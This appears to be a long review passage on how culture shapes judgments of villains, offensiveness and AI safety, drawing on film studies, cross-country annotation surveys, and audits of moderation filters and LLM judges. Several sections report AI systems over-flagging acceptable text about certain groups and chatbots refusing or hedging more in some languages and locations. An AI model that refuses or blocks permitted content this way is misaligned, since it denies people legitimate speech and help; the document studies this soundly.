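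These gaps concern how caring and fair the characters were, which is close to, but not the same as, whether they were heroes or villains. The coders also knew how each story ended when they judged who was attractive. They were supposed to record how attractive the filmmakers meant each character to be, but a witch may look uglier to someone who has watched her poison a princess.

The Debrief's *Children's Animated Movies May Promote Bias Through Their Depiction of These Characters* describes University of Colorado research which found that animated characters with crossed or drifting eyes were more likely to be villains, sidekicks or fools. Animators choose every feature of a face, so these eyes are deliberate. But because the finding covers fools as well as villains, it is better evidence of stigma than of a link with danger.

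Audiences respond to such signals. Gehman and colleagues cite experiments by Matthew Grizzard and others, who varied characters' facial expressions, hair and clothing colour, and attractiveness. People judged the heroic-looking versions more moral on all five values, including fairness and loyalty, which are hard to read from a face. Because the experimenters changed several features at once, the result doesn't separate the effect of looks from that of a menacing expression.

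Conduct still separates heroes from villains better than anything else. On care and fairness combined, the heroes in the 42 films averaged 4.27 and the villains 1.52 (d = 3.03), so the two groups barely overlapped. *What can heroes and villains teach young audiences* (2025), an analysis of Disney film synopses, likewise found that villains were more likely to violate care and fairness in pursuit of power. The difference is partly a matter of definition, since characters come to count as villains by harming people.

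Villains in the American films respected authority more than heroes did, averaging 4.21 against 2.70. In *Monsters, Inc.*, for example, the heroes defy their boss to save a lost toddler. Gehman and colleagues studied only American films, but they suggest that heroes in less individualistic countries might show more respect for authority. If so, a persona that urges a teenager to defy her parents could remind one annotator of a hero and another of a villain.

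Their second study found a division of this kind within a single sample. They gave 110 volunteers moral dilemmas from children's films and asked how well different endings modelled virtue. In one, based on *Old Yeller*, a boy must decide whether to shoot a deer to feed his family. The more conservative the volunteers were, the higher they rated endings that put loyalty or authority first, such as shooting the deer. They also rated endings that put care and fairness first lower, but that relationship was weaker. The volunteers were mostly white and self-selected, so the study is weak evidence of how large the divide is among Americans.

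On a trial set of 41 characters, the two coders had a kappa of 0.92 for who was a hero or a villain. Their kappa for trustworthiness, courage and motivation was below 0.50, and the researchers dropped those traits from the analysis. Both coders were white women, so even people of similar background can agree on who the villain is and disagree about whom to trust. For an AI persona, trustworthiness is the more useful judgment, because a user needs to know whether to believe what it says. High agreement on who is a villain does not mean that annotators would agree on who is trustworthy.

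### Stories written by language models

Language models learn to write from text that includes plot summaries, scripts and reviews, so they may have picked up the same associations. The film researchers' method would be a good way to test this. A researcher could ask a model for thousands of short stories without specifying anyone's nationality, then count how often characters of each background are villains.

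A researcher counting villains would have to adjust for how often each group appears. Suppose a model writes 900 characters with English names and 100 with Russian names, and makes villains of 90 and 30 of them. Three-quarters of the villains have English names, yet a Russian character is three times as likely to be a villain (30% against 10%). The researcher would also have to count villains separately from other demeaning roles. For example, a model might repeatedly cast immigrants as helpless people whom a hero rescues, which stereotypes them but gives readers no reason to think they are dangerous.

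Any such bias could affect an AI persona twice. A user might ask a model to profile a "mysterious fortune-teller", and the model might add a foreign accent and a sinister smile that the user didn't request. If a platform then uses a similar model as its annotator, that model may treat those details as signs of a villain without being told to.

### From film cues to persona labels

The film studies show that these cues are available to annotators, but not that annotators rely on them when judging AI personas. Some cues may not carry over, because the children in Toronto heard voices and many AI personas exist mainly as text. An annotator will notice a written persona's accent only if the profile mentions it or the creator writes it into the dialogue. A name, a portrait or a stated nationality could have the same effect as an accent, but a study of voices cannot show that.

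The cues probably matter more when annotators see less of the persona. An annotator who reads a long conversation with a fortune-teller persona can check whether it asked for money, but one who sees only a name, a portrait and a line of description has little to go on except the sort of detail that film-makers use to signal a villain. Researchers could test this by having one group of annotators label personas from their profiles and another label them from their conversations. If the first group marked more of the foreign or effeminate personas as harmful, and the conversations did not support those labels, that group would probably be relying on the cues.

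## Surveys and labelling studies across cultures

Researchers can test whether people's ideas of a villain depend on culture by asking people in many countries to rate the same characters. For *“Heroes” and “Villains” of World History across Cultures* (2015), Hanke, Liu and colleagues asked 6,902 university students in 37 countries, mostly in 2007 and 2008, to rate 40 historical figures from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Most of the figures came from earlier surveys, in which people in at least two countries had put them among the ten most important in world history.

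For each figure, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation with countries as the groups, so a high value suggests a divide between countries. The table gives some of the results.

| Figure | Average rating | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6.11 | 0.06 |
| Martin Luther King | 5.84 | 0.17 |
| Abraham Lincoln | 5.18 | 0.19 |
| Buddha | 5.06 | 0.04 |
| Saddam Hussein | 2.41 | 0.27 |
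| Osama bin Laden | 2.17 | 0.25 |
| Adolf Hitler | 1.76 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.25 for bin Laden means that about a quarter of the variation in his ratings was between countries and the rest was among students in the same country. His ratings had a standard deviation of 1.29 points, so national averages typically fell about 0.65 points from the overall average, and individual students about 1.1 points from their own country's average. Even for one of the most divisive people on the list, a student's nationality was a weak predictor of their rating.

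Hanke and colleagues conclude that students around the world agree more about heroes than about villains. The intraclass correlation, which is higher when countries disagree more, averaged 0.10 for the eight best-liked figures and 0.18 for the eight least-liked. Excluding Saddam Hussein and bin Laden lowers the second average only to 0.16. Lincoln and King, though, divided countries slightly more than Hitler did.

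A low correlation does not always mean that people agree. Buddha has one of the lowest correlations in the survey but also the widest spread of individual ratings, so students disagreed about him a great deal, but within their own countries. The Qin Emperor, who unified China, also scored 0.04. Students everywhere rated him as neutral, perhaps because many knew little about him.

Students in mainly Muslim countries rated Saddam Hussein and bin Laden close to the midpoint, while students elsewhere rated them negatively. There were only four such countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Tunisia), with 594 students between them. Hanke and colleagues suspect that some of these students saw the two men as opponents of Western imperialism, but they did not ask students for their reasons.

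The researchers also sorted the students into four groups by their pattern of ratings instead of by country. One group, which they called "Political Realists", rated communist dictators and conquerors somewhat positively. It included 82% of the Chinese students and almost none of the Americans, but only 13% of the Japanese and 10% of the Singaporeans. Indian students were spread fairly evenly across the four groups. A platform that recruited "Asian annotators" as a single category would get very different panels depending on which countries they came from.

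The students were 22 years old on average, and older or less educated people might have answered differently. They also rated their feelings about a person, which differs from judging whether a persona is dangerous. A student who detests Hitler may see nothing wrong with a Hitler persona that answers questions in a history lesson. Recent events also seem to have affected the ratings. George W. Bush, who was in office or had just left when most of the students responded, scored lower than Stalin, and Genghis Khan was rated nearly neutral.

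### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Labelling online comments is closer to what a platform's annotators do. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the 40 were plainly harmless comments included as a check, and the researchers removed anyone who failed it. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

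Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China and culturally related countries (both 0.80). The largest gap is only about 0.4 of a point, but with so many ratings, the differences between regions were statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs. The differences persisted when the researchers adjusted separately for age, gender and social status. They were smaller, but did not disappear, among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

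North Americans, Western Europeans and people in Oceania marked fewer comments as offensive than Arabs, Latin Americans, Africans and Indians did. This is evidence against the suspicion that Western annotators impose their taboos on the world. An all-Western pool of annotators can still be a problem, because a filter trained on its labels would tend to leave up comments that people elsewhere want removed.

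However, the pattern doesn't divide neatly between the West and everyone else. China was the most lenient country, with an average below 0.6. Across all 21 countries, the link between similarity to American culture and fewer offensive labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). It became significant only when the researchers excluded China. The Chinese sample's unusual age profile gave them some reason to do this, but removing the country that fits a pattern worst usually makes the pattern look stronger. Countries that score high on individualism, a trait people usually associate with the West, also tended to give higher offensiveness ratings.

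It is also risky to assume that people who are lenient in one kind of judgment will be lenient in another. A Swede who isn't bothered by a rude comment may still object strongly to a fortune-teller persona that gives medical advice.

Individual differences between annotators accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, about eleven times as much as country (2.9%) and region (0.7%) combined. The 2.9% for country isn't comparable to the 25% for bin Laden, because it reflects how strict a country's annotators are on average over thousands of comments. If Egyptians are stricter than Germans about blasphemy but more relaxed about insults to some group, the two differences can cancel out in the average.

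In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) examined the disagreements comment by comment. They used the same participants and comments, so this is a second analysis of one experiment, not a replication. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a gender, sexual or religious group, even though the researchers had picked the comparison comments because earlier annotators were split on them. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while most in India, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. North America and Western Europe were on opposite sides despite having nearly the same average strictness. This single example is weak evidence, however, because a regional majority may be only two people out of three.

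People within a region did not agree much either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with people from other regions. In the Sinosphere, both scores were 0.09. When the researchers grouped annotators by moral values instead, agreement within the six groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, and the highest score was above that of any region.

### Moral values behind the labels

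To learn why regions differed, Davani and colleagues had every participant complete a questionnaire of 36 moral statements after the labelling. It measures concern for care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Concern for care and purity helped explain the regional differences.

Personal values predicted the labels better than national ones. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the increase was 0.05. The national averages had no significant effect. This is a correlation, and people who have just read dozens of hostile comments may answer questions about kindness differently than they would have beforehand.

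If the result carries over to AI personas, purity deserves particular attention, because some annotators may find a persona that channels spirits or speaks as a demon contaminating even if it treats every user well. Someone who objects on grounds of care will want to know what the persona did to users, but its identity may be enough for someone who objects on grounds of purity.

The researchers also compared the labels with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates how toxic a comment is. The tool agreed most with annotators in Latin America and the Arab countries and least with those in Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest this is because companies hire many of their annotators in poorer countries, in which case a product built by an American company may not reproduce American judgments.

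### Comments that only one group flags

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) set out to pool the evidence from many such studies. They searched 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets, including D3CODE, that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict safety ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was modest, explaining on average a further 4.6% of the differences between raters.

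They then asked how many items a platform would miss if it left some cultures out. They sorted countries into four quadrants using two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Sweden, for example, is secular and self-expressive. An item counts as "culturally sensitive" if people in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe.

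To find such items, the researchers estimated for each quadrant the probability H that a majority of its people would call the item unsafe. They assumed at the start that every rate of unsafe votes was equally likely, and then updated this assumption with the votes. Suppose that three out of three raters in one quadrant flag a fortune-teller's message and one out of three does so in another. The formula gives H = 0.94 for the first quadrant and 0.31 for the second. The score is the probability that the first would flag the message and the second would not:

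0.94 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.65

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the message counts as culturally sensitive. About 10% of the items in most of the datasets met this threshold. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, which this message would not meet, the share fell to about 3%.

With so few raters, chance alone can make an item count as sensitive. If exactly half the people in each quadrant find a message unsafe, there is no cultural difference, but a researcher who draws three raters from each quadrant will still get a score above 0.5 about 22% of the time. The real error should be smaller, because many items in these datasets had more raters and few are so evenly split. But 10% is a rough estimate and may well be too high.

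In the D3CODE data, raters in the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant flagged 289 items that no other quadrant flagged, and raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant flagged 126 such items, so leaving out either group would have missed some sensitive items. Two other datasets showed the same tendency. For example, all five raters in a more traditional quadrant found a comment scolding the Roman Catholic Church harmful, while none of eight secular raters did. The raters who objected to another comment, which praised Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality, were mostly secular and self-expressive.

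Saakyan and colleagues, however, count only missed dangers. They record one whenever a single quadrant objects to an item, and they do not count the items a platform would wrongly remove by deferring to that quadrant. If only traditional raters flag a persona of a gay priest, the method counts this as a danger everyone else missed, but removing the persona could equally be an unfair restriction. The votes alone cannot settle which it is, because that depends on how a platform ought to combine divided ratings.

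### Newer studies and their raters

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) uses requests for images that look innocent to most people but contain a gesture, symbol or phrase with a harmful meaning in one culture. Its cultural raters are language models instructed to take on a cultural identity, which the paper calls an imperfect proxy. Saakyan and colleagues give a reason for caution about such raters. They asked four models to predict each quadrant's verdict, and on the only dataset that covered all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that calls everything unsafe.

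In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), human annotators rate a chatbot's responses separately for safety and for cultural appropriateness. This distinction is useful for personas, because an annotator could call a fortune-teller tasteless without also calling it dangerous. However, the panels are small. The Indian panel had twelve people, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, and four people can hardly represent all Tamil speakers.

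In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers South-East Asian languages and cultures, annotators agreed strongly about what was clearly safe or clearly harmful and much less about what was "sensitive". This finding is partly circular, because an item was also labelled "sensitive" when the annotators had no majority.

*Just a strange pic* (2025) examined how people judge the safety of AI-generated images. Most annotators thought an image would harm others more than it harmed them, but this gap was much smaller among Black annotators than among White ones. In one case involving a racial slur, all the Black annotators labelled the image safe and all the others labelled it unsafe. People who rate a fortune-teller persona may likewise be guessing how easily it would fool others, so two annotators who agree that it would never fool them could still disagree about whether other people need a warning.

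### Labelling heroes, villains and victims

Another group of studies examines judgments about the role a person or group plays in a story, such as villain, rather than whether a text is offensive or unsafe. The two coders of children's films in the previous section agreed almost perfectly on who was a villain, but filmmakers have an hour or more to make a villain obvious, and the role is harder to judge in political memes and news articles.

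In *IRON-Meme*, Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) had three students label 1,410 political memes. For each meme, the students named the social groups it depicted, decided whether it sided with or targeted each group, and chose from nine roles: hero, villain, victim, sage, fool, charmer, monster, winner and loser.

The students agreed most about viewpoint (a Jaccard score of 0.794), less about identity (0.660) and least about roles (0.532). Viewpoint had only two options, which makes chance agreement more likely. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this, was highest for identity (0.694), followed by viewpoint (0.594) and roles (0.509). The role scores cover all nine roles together, so they don't show that "villain" was an especially difficult label.

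All three annotators were 24 years old and studied social or political science. If people that similar often disagree about roles, disagreement between an annotator in Stockholm and one in Durban does not by itself show a cultural difference. A researcher would first have to know how often two annotators in Stockholm disagree.

The published dataset also makes the task look easier than it was. The researchers kept a label only if at least two students had chosen it, and they dropped about a fifth of the memes because the students reached no consensus. A classifier trained on the rest would have no examples of the hardest cases.

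"Loser" made up 45.5% of the labels for women in the memes, but Bollici and colleagues trace 136 of these 140 cases to a single collection built to study misogyny, so the percentage is weak evidence about society. In memes from a feminist forum, women were mostly labelled victims and never losers. A count of villain labels on a character platform would similarly depend on who creates the characters.

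Agreement on villains in news articles was somewhat higher than agreement on roles in memes, though the tasks and measures differ. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, asked four annotators to pick the main hero, villain and victim in American articles about climate change. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another score that corrects for chance. Agreement was lowest for villains, at 0.67, compared with 0.76 for heroes and 0.81 for victims.

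The same researchers tried two ways of classifying a whole article. When annotators picked one of 16 storylines from a list of descriptions, they agreed 37% of the time. Agreement rose to 63% when annotators answered narrower questions, such as who the villain was and whether the article favoured action, and the researchers worked out the storyline from the answers. A platform might get more consistent labels by asking annotators whether a persona requested money or discouraged the user from seeing a doctor, rather than whether it is a villain.

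*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers five languages but does not appear to supply the missing cultural comparison. The researchers collected 1,378 articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine, in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. Annotators labelled the people and groups in them as protagonists, antagonists or innocents, and chose among 22 finer roles such as "guardian", "tyrant" and "scapegoat". Agreement between annotators (alpha) was between 0.44 and 0.47 in four of the languages and 0.73 in Bulgarian. The researchers attribute the Bulgarian result to the small number of people and groups to label. That may be part of the explanation, but the Russian articles had only slightly more per article and produced the lowest agreement.

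Each team labelled only articles in its own language, so the study can't show whether Bulgarians and Russians would cast the same person as the villain. To find out, the researchers would have had to give every team translations of the same articles.

Annotators in these studies also had to record how a text portrays someone, regardless of their own opinion of that person. Two people with opposite views of Vladimir Putin can agree that an article presents him as a guardian. On a character platform, a character's portrayal and the annotator's own judgement of it often differ, since the hero of a story can still harm the user.

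### Evidence of shared judgment

Cultures also agree about a good deal. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) asked 25 hospital employees in Tehran to rate 150 short scenarios, such as lending money to a struggling friend, on 13 scales including harm, intention and illegality. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique for identifying scales that rise and fall together, they found three underlying factors: breaking norms, intention, and social emotion. An earlier study had found the same three among Americans.

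This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Factor analysis measures how judgments correlate, not how severe they are. If the people in Tehran had rated every scenario a full point more immoral than the Americans did, the factors would have been the same. The sample was also very small, and an expert panel had already removed four scenarios because they did not fit Iranian culture.

A much larger survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, had somewhat similar results. It asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of ten situations. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that the order from least to most appropriate was similar across societies, although some societies were more permissive overall. About 70% of the respondents were students, according to *Large language models underestimate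 and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), so the survey may exaggerate how alike whole populations are. But the samples' values correlated fairly well with those in nationally representative surveys (0.73 to 0.85 on the three measures that could be compared).

In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 6,354 people in six countries to rate how wrong various harmful acts were, on a scale from 1 to 100. For emotional harm, such as mocking a man whose girlfriend has left him, Brazilians gave the harshest ratings, with a baseline of about 84. Americans and Chinese were the most lenient, both about 15 points lower. For physical harm, the Chinese were about 16 points below the Brazilians, but the Americans were only 7.5 points below. People in all six countries therefore condemned these acts, and the differences did not divide Western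 from non-Western countries. The samples were not well matched, since the Brazilians were mostly young women recruited among university students and the Americans came from a general panel with an average age of 35.

The researchers also described the same insult as coming from either a stranger or a member of the participant's family. Among participants who felt equally close to both parties, this changed the rating of emotional harm by about 5 points at most. In this study, the identity of the wrongdoer and the victim affected ratings less than the participant's country did, and both affected them less than individual differences within a country.

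Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. In every country, perceived severity rose slowly at first and then steeply towards the worst content. But respondents in different countries differed significantly over which content was the most severe.

Cultures can thus disagree about where to set the threshold for danger or about how to rank AI personas. Suppose annotators in Stockholm and Durban rank ten personas in the same order of danger, but Stockholm flags the worst four and Durban only the worst two. The platform could settle the disagreement over the two personas that only Stockholm flags by choosing one threshold. But if Stockholm ranks the fortune-teller third and Durban ranks it ninth, no single threshold will satisfy both. The survey of everyday norms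 suggests that disagreement about thresholds is common. The D3CODE comments about religious and sexual groups suggest that disagreement about ranking appears when identity is involved, which is the worry with AI personas.

### The missing test

A limited search found no study that compares how annotators from different cultures label AI personas. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined involves this task. The closest is DICES-990, in which people in the United States and India rated the safety of the same 990 chatbot conversations, not of AI personas.

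*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses "personas" to mean simulated users who talk to the companion app Replika, rather than AI personas, and its labels describe individual messages. One of the labels for these users is "harmful belief", which covers "maladaptive, dangerous, or rigid beliefs" that can sustain harm or hostility. Annotators in Sweden and South Africa might disagree, for example, about whether a user's conviction that her ancestors are punishing her is maladaptive, so the study's materials would be a good starting point for a cultural comparison.

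A direct test would give annotators in several countries the same personas, each in the annotator's own language. Each annotator would read a full conversation and answer separate questions about the persona's role in the story, what it did to the user and whether the platform should restrict it. The researchers would also need an independent record of the persona's conduct, such as how often it asked for money, to tell whether annotators in any country were judging fortune-tellers unfairly.

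The test would need many more annotators than most labelling projects use. By a common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the difference, measured in standard deviations. If country explained 3% of the variation in ratings of a persona, roughly its share in the offensiveness study, two countries would typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and researchers would need about 256 annotators in each. If the persona divided countries as sharply as bin Laden did, about 24 per country would be enough. D3CODE guaranteed only three annotators per region for each comment, which is enough for averages over thousands of comments but too few to draw conclusions about a single comment.

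## Audits of content moderation systems

Large platforms usually check text with a program before any person sees it, and researchers can test that program directly. In an audit, they gather text that should be allowed, tag each passage with the identities it mentions, run everything through the filter and compare the false positive rate, the share of passages wrongly flagged, across identities.

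### Five filters and nine identities

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) audited five services: OpenAI's moderation filter, Google's text moderation service, the toxicity tool Perspective API, Llama Guard (a language model trained to moderate conversations), and Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published.

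The researchers ran about 568,000 passages from seven datasets through each service. Four datasets contain short posts, such as tweets and online comments. The other three contain film plots, summaries of television episodes, and OpenAI's own test texts. The researchers call these three "generative AI" data because people ask chatbots for similar writing, but people wrote most of the text on sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb.

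The researchers used earlier annotators' labels for the posts and American age ratings for films and television, counting a summary as acceptable if the rating was PG-13, its television equivalent or milder. They then tagged text for nine groups: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disabled people. Some posts already had tags. The researchers tagged the rest by searching for identity words, including slurs, and tagged films using sources such as Wikipedia's categories. On a hand-tagged dataset, the word search matched the human tags at least 93% of the time for every group.

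Their main measure is a ratio, the group's false positive rate divided by the rate for the whole dataset. For example, 29,117 acceptable posts concerned non-Christian religions, and OpenAI's filter flagged 12,880 of them, or 44%. It wrongly flagged about 20% of all acceptable posts:

ratio = 0.442 / 0.202 = 2.19

A ratio of 1 means the filter treats the group's text like the rest of the dataset. All the groups can score above 1 at once, because many passages have no identity tag. The table gives the ratios for the three services that return a plain yes or no.

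| Text about | OpenAI, posts | Llama Guard, posts | Claude, posts | OpenAI, longer texts | Llama Guard, longer texts | Claude, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 5.05 | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 2.95 | 0.51 | 1.46 |
| White people | 2.04 | 2.33 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.25 | 2.95 | 0.57 | 1.53 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.51 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
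| Non-Christians | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 2.26 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Disabled people | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.88 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

Proebsting and colleagues conclude that wrongful flagging exceeded the base rate for every group except straight people and Christians, but their table does not fully match this. All three filters wrongly flagged posts about disability less often than average, and OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged longer texts about straight people almost twice as often as average. Only texts about men and non-Christians were wrongly flagged more often than average in every column.

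The finding about non-Christian religions is the most robust. Non-Christian text also fared worse on all five services in regressions that accounted for all nine tags together and for the length and type of text. With OpenAI's filter, text with the non-Christian tag had roughly three times the odds of being wrongly flagged.

The results for men and white people do not fit the view that filters simply favour majorities. One likely reason for these results is that posts that name a race or a sex are often arguments. The researchers read 50 posts that OpenAI's filter had wrongly flagged and found that 42 were about politics.

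The filters did better on the longer texts, with the overall false positive rate falling from about 20% to 3% for OpenAI's and from about 20% to 6% for Llama Guard. Proebsting and colleagues suspect that the summaries were easier because little on Wikipedia or IMDb is shocking. OpenAI's filter also made fewer errors on non-Christian text, wrongly flagging about one in seven of the longer texts compared with 44% of posts, but its ratio for this group roughly doubled, from 2.19 to 4.35. Both measures are needed to see that errors on non-Christian text became less common while the relative gap between it and other text grew.

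### Why the filters made mistakes

The reasons for wrongful flags differed by group, often in line with stereotypes. The filters tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate or violence, and text about sexual orientation, straight or gay, as sexual content. Violence was the most common theme in the longer texts that most services wrongly flagged, even though the films and programmes were rated suitable for teenagers. Llama Guard flagged a one-sentence summary in which a seer reads an earl's future and tells him that a rival seeks his death. One case is not enough to tell whether the seer or the death set off the filter.

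One of the datasets helps separate the effect of identity words from that of the surrounding text by inserting different words into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". OpenAI had trained its filter on phrases built this way, and the filter's ratio was zero or close to zero for seven of the nine groups. The ratio for LGBT terms was still 3.59, although this represents only 79 wrongful flags among 7,400 acceptable phrases. Training can evidently remove an association that developers look for. But the ratio for men was zero on these phrases and 5.05 on the longer texts, so a filter that does well on short phrases may still treat a group's stories unfairly.

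Some of the "wrongful" flags may also have been correct, since text about a group includes attacks on it. One post in the study claims that immigrants are being used to eliminate Europeans and will insist that everyone obey Islam. The original annotators had passed it, so Llama Guard's flag counts as an error, but many readers would agree with the flag. Some of the apparent suppression of text about Muslims may therefore be the removal of hostility towards them.

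The film data's non-Christian category groups films about Buddhism and Judaism with films about Satanism, Spiritism and Voodoo. Films about Satanism may well be bloodier than films about nuns, so the filter could be reacting to gore rather than to religion. Most spirit mediums would also fall into this category, so someone creating a medium persona can't tell from the ratio how the filter would treat it. The standard of acceptability is also American. Offensiveness ratings differ between countries, so an audit based on Indian film ratings might find different errors.

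The results describe the services as they were in 2024, and the services may have changed since. Perspective API came closest to treating groups equally, with a worst overall ratio of 1.58, and its makers had worked on this kind of bias for years.

### Dialect and the word "shaheed"

Researchers had already found similar errors on social media. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), which Proebsting and colleagues cite, Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as toxic. The bias began with the human labels used for training. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. Classifiers could make the same mistake with a persona that speaks in a dialect, even one that treats users kindly.

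The Arabic word "shaheed" shows how a written rule can produce such errors on a large scale. It is often translated as "martyr", but speakers also use it for someone who dies in an accident, and in some communities it is a personal name. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed any post that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous people and organisations, even a news report, because it treated the word as praise. Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase.

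Meta began reconsidering the rule in 2020, could not reach agreement internally and asked the Board for advice in 2023. In March 2024 the Board called the ban too broad and said it disproportionately affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word. It proposed removing posts containing the word only if they broke another rule or included one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a call or stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that was on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation could stay up.

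Meta had proposed six signals. Its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that staff then tried the Oversight Board's version on real posts from several markets and found that three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. Meta gave no figures. In July 2024, it agreed to adopt the Board's rule in full. The Board later wrote that the old policy had led to unfair removals for millions of users.

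Meta declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region, so outsiders still cannot compare accuracy across them to find the next such error. They have only complaints to go on. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) describes an alleged 3,520 cases of suspended accounts, reduced visibility and other restrictions. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from that number without knowing how many similar posts Meta left alone, or how many of the 3,520 broke its rules. Complaints also concern other regions. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that the Board also criticised removals of posts about American protests and Brazil's election, which Meta blamed on technical glitches.

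### Moderators with political personas

Language models are an attractive replacement for word bans because they can consider context, but their judgments can shift with the role they are given. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a 62-item political questionnaire while adopting each of 200,000 personas. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme answers and had the model label posts or memes as hateful or not in each role.

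Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy hardly changed with the persona's politics. It was about 78.9% with authoritarian-right personas and 77.9% with libertarian-left ones. But the model flagged 31.5% of posts with the authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% with the libertarian-left ones. The published figures imply that, for every 10,000 posts, the model caught about 210 more hateful posts with libertarian-left personas and wrongly flagged about 310 more acceptable ones, changes that nearly cancel out in the accuracy score. Five of the six models flagged the most content with libertarian-left personas.

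The researchers also tested 688 hateful statements about political groups. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), an account written after the work appeared in a journal, reports that left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to hate against their own side.

These effects come from personas chosen because they were extreme, so a milder instruction would probably do less. An earlier study from the same group, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that political personas made little difference, but it used one model and only memes. Neither study shows how conservatives or socialists would label the posts, because a model's imitation of a conservative may be a caricature. In practice, a platform that tells its LLM judge to act as "a concerned parent" might change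 which characters it restricts, and it might not see the change in its accuracy figures.

### Location and language

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, presented in February 2026) examines how chatbots handle sensitive statements. The researchers collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 13 languages and connections from 12 countries. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused outright ("hard" moderation) or evaded the point, lectured or answered only in part ("soft" moderation).

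The models moderated 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The researchers speculate that models are more cautious in Zulu because their training data contains little of it. Some of the statements ask for things that a chatbot should refuse, such as instructions for a bomb, so these figures are not error rates, and the gap could mean too much caution in Zulu or too little in Portuguese.

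Russia had the highest moderation rate of any location, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but the comparison is misleading because Russia's figure covers fewer models. From Russia, the researchers could not reach the OpenAI and Google models they were testing online, including GPT-4.1, which moderated least (20.6%). They could reach Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated most (38.4%). Russia's average could therefore be high even if every model treated Russians like everyone else.

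Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the connection came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant, but the researchers did not repeat each query and do not know what caused the difference.

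A larger gap appeared between models from different countries. On statements about religion in China, the online version of the Chinese model DeepSeek moderated 41.4% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7%. This is consistent with models carrying the norms of the place where they are made, but it could equally reflect Chinese law, which companies must follow whatever their staff believe.

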